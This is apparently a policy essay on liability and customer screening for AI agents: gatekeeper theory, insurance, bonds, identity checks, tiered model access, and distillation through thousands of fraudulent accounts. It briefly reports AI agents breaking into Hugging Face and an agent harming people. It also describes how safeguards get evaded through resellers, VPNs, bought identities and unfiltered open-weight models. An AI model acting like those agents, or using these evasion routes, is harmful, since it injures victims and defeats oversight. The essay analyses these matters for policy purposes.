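A second proposal, the AI liability directive, covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims suing a careless operator in Europe therefore still depend on each country's rules of proof.

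Responsibility for one agent may also lie with several companies. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. The MJ Rathbun agent used OpenClaw's software, GitHub's hosting and models from several providers, and its operator said no single provider could see everything the agent did.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is much simpler in this respect, because OpenAI both made and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The state sued on 16 November 2026, alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. The case has only begun, but OpenAI, unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, is easy to find and able to pay.

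### When should a gatekeeper pay?

If the wrongdoer can't pay, people who sue tend to turn to related parties with "deep pockets", as Overcoming Bias puts it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should do this to someone who neither commits the misconduct nor chiefly benefits from it, but might be able to prevent it. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions:

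1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer would deter it.
2. The gatekeeper doesn't already have enough private reason to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives they have.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The fraud group clearly meets the first condition. The others depend on the gatekeeper.

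| Gatekeeper | What it can observe | What the group can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Every request to its own model | Another provider, or an open-weight model |
| Server host | Little, until somebody complains | Another host, or its own machines |
| Platform | Accounts, posts and messages on its site | Another platform, if its victims are there too |
| Payment firm | Transfers, and complaints from victims | Another bank, or cryptocurrency |

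Model providers do well on the fourth condition because they process everything their model reads and writes, but badly on the third because a wrongdoer can go elsewhere. Shambaugh observed that commercial chatbots often refused even to discuss his case, whereas models on people's own computers have no such filters. Server hosts fail both conditions, though they can switch a machine off after a complaint.

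Payment firms do better on the third condition when victims pay by card or bank transfer, but the two methods differ on the second. A seller's bank may have to cover refunds on card payments, so it already has a reason to look for fraud. With a bank transfer, the victim normally bears the loss. In October 2024, Britain began requiring banks to reimburse most victims tricked into sending a transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. This gives the receiving bank a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers.

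The fraud group can't easily replace platforms, because it has to go where its victims are. GitHub was also the gatekeeper best placed to deal with MJ Rathbun, since the agent's code, comments and blog all depended on its GitHub account. GitHub could have suspended that account without knowing who the operator was, but US law gave it no reason to. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) explains that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services whether they remove unlawful content or fail to act on it, even after a warning.

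Two court decisions before that law show how liability can discourage screening. In 1991, a court held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a newsletter in its library because, in the court's view, CompuServe did not screen uploads. In 1995, another court held that Prodigy could be liable for a user's message because it did screen messages. A service could therefore reduce its risk by not screening. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that model makers could have the same incentive if liability depends on what they knew. A rule could avoid this by penalising a company for skipping specified checks, whether or not it knew of the harm.

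### The customers a gatekeeper refuses

A gatekeeper that can be held liable may refuse far too many customers, much as banks close innocent customers' accounts to avoid fines. Suppose a hosting company earns $100 a year from each customer and must pay $50,000 if a customer's agent commits fraud. If one of 300 new businesses is a fraudster, the expected liability is about $167 per customer, which is more than the host earns, so it refuses them all. If an agent is worth $1,200 a year to each honest business, the refusals cost the 299 honest businesses a total of $358,800 a year to prevent $50,000 of harm.

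The host makes this mistake because it loses only its own $100 when it refuses a customer. Other hosts have the same incentive, so the businesses may be unable to find a host. Kraakman counted costs to innocent third parties, but Laidlaw complains that traditional gatekeeper theory treats the people being screened mainly as sources of misconduct and pays little attention to their rights. *The New Gatekeepers*, which studies firms that must police their business partners for the government, warns that a badly designed duty gives such firms power without accountability.

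Negligence is a better rule than strict liability for gatekeepers on this point. If making a $20 check protects the host from liability, it will make the check and keep the $80, even if one fraudster in the group gets through. But that fraudster's victims will recover nothing from the host.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar bargain for model developers. Those that joined an approved oversight scheme would be immune from tort suits over their users' misuse, though not from claims under consumer protection and other statutes. Full immunity should reduce needless refusals, but it would leave developers with little financial incentive to do more than the scheme requires. A weaker version in the same proposal would preserve some of that incentive, because courts would only presume that the developer was not liable, and the victim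 could try to prove otherwise.

### Compulsory insurance

A law can also require operators to carry insurance, as many places do for drivers. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person expects to pay $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, which is much closer to the expected harm of $10,000.

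Insurance can also make operators more careful, but only if the insurer can see what they do. The operator with $25,000 would pay $3,000 for full cover without access limits and $1,000 with them, before the insurer's own costs, so it would spend $600 on the limits to save $2,000. If the insurer couldn't tell which operators had the limits, it would charge everyone the same, and the operator would have no reason to buy them. Insurers may find agents easier to check than many human activities, because their software could read an agent's permissions and spending limits directly. It would be harder to check whether anyone reads the agent's warnings.

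Some honest operators would have to give up their agents. Shavell points out that a person may gain more from an activity than the harm it is likely to cause, and still be unable to afford the premium. For example, a new business that expects an agent to earn it $5,000 by the end of the year might not have $1,000 for the premium at the start. Requiring operators to own a minimum amount of assets excludes even more people, including some who could easily pay for the expected harm but not for the worst case.

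Insurance does little to screen out the fraud group. The group will not buy it unless a website or bank demands proof of cover. If one does, the group can set up a front company that looks like the bicycle shop and buy a policy at the shop's price. A $1,000 policy for the whole company costs $1 for each of the group's 1,000 agents. Insurers also generally refuse to pay for harm that a customer caused on purpose, so the policy might not compensate the victims.

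### Bonds

A bond is money that an operator deposits and loses if its agent does harm. It should separate honest operators from fraudsters better than a premium does, because honest operators get it back. Suppose the law requires a $50,000 bond from each operator. A fraud group that makes $5,000 a month loses money if the authorities catch it and seize the bond within ten months. But an honest shop with only $40,000 can't post the bond. It could pay a surety company to guarantee the sum, if one would accept such a small business.

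A bond of $50 per agent would be much fairer to the shop, which would deposit $50 while the group still deposited $50,000. Like a $50 credential, though, it would hardly affect the invoice fraudster with a single agent, and an airline with 10,000 agents would have to tie up $500,000. The $50 would also cover very little of the $2,000 that each of the fraud group's victims loses. A bond small enough for every honest operator to afford can discourage fraud that needs many agents, but it can't compensate many victims.

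*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that agents would run and identifiable people would own. The company would hold the money and computing power its agents need for their goals. Damages would reduce those resources, so the agents would have a reason to avoid causing harm. If an owner gives the company only $1,000, the judgment-proof problem returns because the company can't pay larger damages. The proposal would let courts hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but a fraudster could name a stranger as the owner, as fraudsters already do with ordinary companies.

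## Can model and computing providers screen out bad customers?

Lawsuits and insurance work only on operators who can be found. A supplier can turn a fraudster away before any harm occurs, without going to court. Companies that sell access to AI models now screen customers this way, which helps most when the misuse requires abilities that only the newest models have. An older model is good enough for ordinary fraud, so fraudsters don't need these companies' approval.

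### Why suppliers look like a chokepoint

Every agent needs a model and a computer to run it on. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI supply most of the strongest models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out more than half of the world's cloud computing. A rule for these five companies could therefore affect millions of operators, much as pressure on a few banks affected dozens of shops advertised through spam.

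The law leaves much of this screening to the companies. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act puts relatively little emphasis on malicious use of agents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is much more demanding and includes extensive measures to prevent misuse.

Some adversaries don't depend on these suppliers, though. An attacker may need one of the newest models to find unknown flaws in a web browser, but not to write to pensioners pretending to be their bank.

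### How model providers check customers

Anthropic asks some Claude users for a government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the request can come when someone tries to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. The first checks took place in April 2026, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* describes a similar check on organisations that want to use OpenAI's newest models.

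OpenAI also varies what its models will do according to how much it knows about the customer. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) set out three levels of access for computer security work.

| Access | Who gets it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Any customer | General work, with the standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Defenders whom OpenAI has vetted | Finding flaws, analysing malware, checking that a repair works |
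| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A smaller group, under stronger checks | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences |

OpenAI illustrated the difference with a request to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw, which a defender might use to check a repair. The ordinary model refused. With Trusted Access, the model wrote the demonstration but would not try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote it and tried it on a live system.

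Access to the most capable models has been narrower. In April 2026, about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US government while officials reviewed its cybersecurity risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a similar scheme for biology, open to vetted developers and US government partners.

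Providers also run software that monitors requests and answers for signs of misuse. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how much this software adds to the model's own training. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version with the full safeguards refused SecureBio's requests for help in evading biological screening. An early version without the monitoring software rarely refused them until SecureBio reported the problem and OpenAI changed the model. Before that change, the protection came almost entirely from software that OpenAI ran. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such software.

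### Checks on cloud customers

A government could also require cloud companies to find out who rents their computers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this for the United States in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The companies would identify customers who rented enough computing power to develop a leading model, keep records and report the high-risk ones. The government would adjust the threshold over time so that the rules kept covering leading models without burdening other customers. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over export controls on chips, because a cloud company can suspend a customer at any moment, while a chip that has left the country is hard to get back.

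In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, whatever they rented, and to report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on Donald Trump's January 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, and the reports on AI training were based on Joe Biden's October 2023 order. The department hadn't issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025, and Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back. The 2021 order stayed in force, but the department doesn't seem to have issued a final rule since.

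Checks of this kind suit large training projects, because few customers need thousands of specialised chips for months and a cloud company can hardly overlook one that does. The fraud group's million messages a year come to only about two a minute. One desktop computer with a good graphics card could write them using an open-weight model. If the computer cost $3,000, the group would spend 5% of one year's profit and would not need a cloud company.

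Requiring every cloud customer to prove their identity would therefore burden many ordinary businesses without stopping the group. It might still help police trace hackers who rent servers, though it would help less when hackers use stolen or borrowed identities, as happens at banks.

### Thousands of false accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The technique, called distillation, trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. It is common and often legitimate, but Anthropic prohibits competitors from doing it with Claude and doesn't sell Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to the three companies, including over 13 million to MiniMax. None of them had responded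 publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest programmers would exceed, so a single account might have looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because many accounts sent similar requests and, in DeepSeek's case, shared payment methods and timing. It then used technical records to attribute the traffic to particular companies and, for DeepSeek, to particular researchers. Comparing accounts revealed more than checking each customer's details at sign-up.

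But bans didn't keep the companies out for long. Anthropic found that they had bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Resellers have customers besides AI companies. Qian describes a market in which Chinese students, professors, hobbyists and software developers buy access to Claude, and says that a reseller can replace banned accounts within hours.

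### The price of resold access

Qian found that resellers usually charge about 1 yuan, or 14 US cents, for usage that Anthropic sells for $1. If screening made access scarce, resellers should charge more than the official price.

Suppose model access accounts for one of the four cents that the fraud group spends on each message, or $10,000 a year. If the group evaded the controls by buying from resellers, it would pay $1,400 instead. Counting only the difference in price, its profit would rise from $60,000 to $68,600.

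Resellers keep the price low by taking advantage of discounts and free trials, and some pay with stolen cards. They may also cheat their customers, who can't see which model is answering. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by researchers at CISPA, a German computer security institute, which found that many had swapped models. A resold model that was supposed to be Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a set of medical questions, compared with 84% for the real one.

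Resellers can also read everything that passes through their servers. Some Chinese developers told Qian that resellers make their real profit by selling these records, but nobody has verified how often this happens. A criminal who buys resold access therefore gives the reseller a record of the crime, which the reseller might sell or use for blackmail, or which the police might seize.

These risks are part of the adversary cost, but the 14-cent price doesn't include them. They matter little to a group that sends simple scam messages and would hardly notice a weaker model, but more to someone who needs the best model to work reliably on a difficult attack, or who has secrets to protect. The price also comes from a market that mostly serves programmers, so a provider could make one dangerous use expensive by monitoring for it more closely, without changing the general price.

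Buying a false identity directly is not very expensive either. In an earlier black market, buyers paid less than $30 each for iris scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya, to use with the digital identity project Worldcoin. Suppose an identity that passes a model provider's check costs $30. If the provider bans each account after 10,000 messages, the fraud group needs 100 identities a year and pays $3,000. If it bans them after 500 messages, the group needs 2,000 identities and loses its whole profit. Quick bans therefore matter, as quick cancellation does for a registered agent's credential, but the group can still turn to a reseller or an open-weight model.

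### What bans have achieved

OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had banned accounts belonging to two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian campaign had used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. It had also set up a false research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The Iranian campaign had invented seven journalists. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the invented names.

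OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators used VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. The bans also came late. The known Iranian articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign had run for about 15 months.

Losing ChatGPT probably didn't cripple either the Russian or the Iranian campaign. In its own report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, OpenAI observed that both closely resembled complex campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), and they could have written those themselves.

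Those reports were very useful to investigators, though. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) explains that the reports described the campaign's work from the inside and gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. OpenAI passed information on both cases to the authorities. If the Russians had used an open-weight model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had nothing to pass on.

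Some banned customers move to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked an influence campaign that Anthropic had exposed that year to an operator that OpenAI had banned in 2024. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published details. Providers that share such evidence can recognise a returning customer sooner. Anthropic now sends technical warning signs to other AI companies, cloud companies and the authorities.

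Providers' threat reports cover only the misuse they caught, so they can't show what share of all misuse that is. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes another group of Russian accounts, which OpenAI banned in August 2026. More bans could mean better detection, more misuse, or both. A company could learn more by hiring testers to open accounts and pose as criminals. It could then publish how many it caught and how long that took.

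### When an older model is enough

Adversaries who can't get a leading model can use an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the leaders on average. In late 2026, open-weight models were still some months behind. The gap varies by task, and whether it offers any protection depends on what the adversary wants to do.

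| What the adversary wants | What is enough | Value of a lag of some months |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing scam messages | An old open-weight model | None |
| Break-ins through well-known weaknesses | A capable open-weight model | Small |
| Unknown flaws in well-defended software | One of the newest models | Large, if defenders use the time |
| Help with a biological weapon | Possibly abilities that open-weight models lack | Large, until an open-weight model has them |

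Recent attacks support the second row. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used software designed for authorised security tests, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the channel through which a customer's software reaches a provider's model.

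The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Better customer screening by model providers would probably do less against these attacks than ordinary precautions by the targets. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. Some may have done so because providers had banned them, and others to save money.

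A week later, the NCSC warned of a threat for which the newest models do matter. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC as calling the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

OpenAI's tests suggest that a few months of model progress can make a large difference to attackers. GPT-6 Cyber turned 948 known Linux flaws into working attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released a little over four months earlier, managed 166, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). An attacker limited to the older model would have had less than a fifth as many working attacks. GPT-6 Cyber's special training for security work probably accounts for part of the difference, so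 an ordinary model released at the same time might have improved by less.

Defenders can use such a lead to fix the flaws. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, began releasing fixes soon after OpenAI reported them. If an open-weight model can find the same flaws six months later, attackers will not be able to use them against people who have updated their browsers. Restricting the model would achieve much less if defenders took a year to fix the flaws.

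The lead is harder to use in biology, where governments can't distribute defenses as a software update. They can use the time to prepare treatments and detection systems, but this preparation can take years. Once an open-weight model with a dangerous ability is public, nobody can recall the copies, and screening customers of other models no longer keeps that ability from anyone.

False accounts may also shorten the lag itself. Anthropic argues that the Chinese companies' fast progress depends in significant part on what they extract from American models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with those companies and supports export controls on chips. If Anthropic is right, one successful evasion can help people who never deal with a reseller, because they can download the resulting model.

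### What honest users pay

Defenders ask for many of the same things as attackers, so safeguards often block their requests. Commercial models wouldn't help Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, for example. Tiered access is meant to solve this problem, but getting approved takes effort. Individuals need a paid plan, extra account protection and a physical security key, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. They also have to pass a government ID check, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports. A security company can easily meet these requirements, but a volunteer who maintains free software might not bother.

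Anthropic's identity check usually takes less than five minutes. It requires a physical document, so people who have only a digital ID or a temporary paper one can't pass. People who pass can still lose their accounts, for example because they opened them in a country Anthropic doesn't serve. Banned users can appeal, but a small business whose agent stops working in the meantime may lose orders.

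The check also creates sensitive records. A company called Persona holds the ID images and selfies for Anthropic, which promises not to train its models on them. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who people are, but it also lets Persona use the data to improve its fraud prevention. That may be reasonable, but it goes beyond confirming one person's identity. Collections of identity data also attract thieves, as South Korea's experience with real-name rules showed.

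People in excluded countries are the largest group of honest people who lose access. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by companies from unsupported countries. It gives national security as its reason for excluding China. The exclusion gives resellers many harmless customers, whose ordinary requests make the resellers' fraudulent accounts harder to recognise. Anthropic has found resellers mixing distillation traffic with other customers' requests to make detection harder.

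### Is the screening worth it?

Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined people and mainly creates a profitable market in getting around the block. Each new check has produced a business that defeats it. Some of the harm falls on people who never use AI. Recruiters pay people in poor countries to complete identity checks for others, and a criminal who obtains the same face scans can open bank accounts with them. The people scanned may then be held responsible for fraud they knew nothing about.

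Supporters can reply that screening can be useful even if it doesn't stop everyone. Delaying attackers by a few months may give defenders enough time to repair the worst software flaws, and misuse on a monitored service leaves evidence that misuse of an open-weight model doesn't. OpenAI also expects to give more people access as its checks improve, so better screening could eventually reduce refusals of honest defenders.

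Both arguments are convincing, but they apply to different customers. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 50,000 do security work that needs the most capable tools. A five-minute ID check for every user would take about 8.3 million hours. An hour of checks for each of the 50,000 would take 50,000 hours and restrict access to the abilities that adversaries can't yet get elsewhere. The stricter check is worth the burden for that smaller group, particularly if the provider also watches what approved customers do.

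For everyone else, providers would do better to look for suspicious patterns across accounts and ask for ID only when they find one. Requiring ID from all users would do little to stop scams and could deprive investigators of some of their best evidence. If OpenAI had required ID, the Russian operators might have moved to a model on their own computers, where nobody at OpenAI would have seen the reports they wrote to their bosses.
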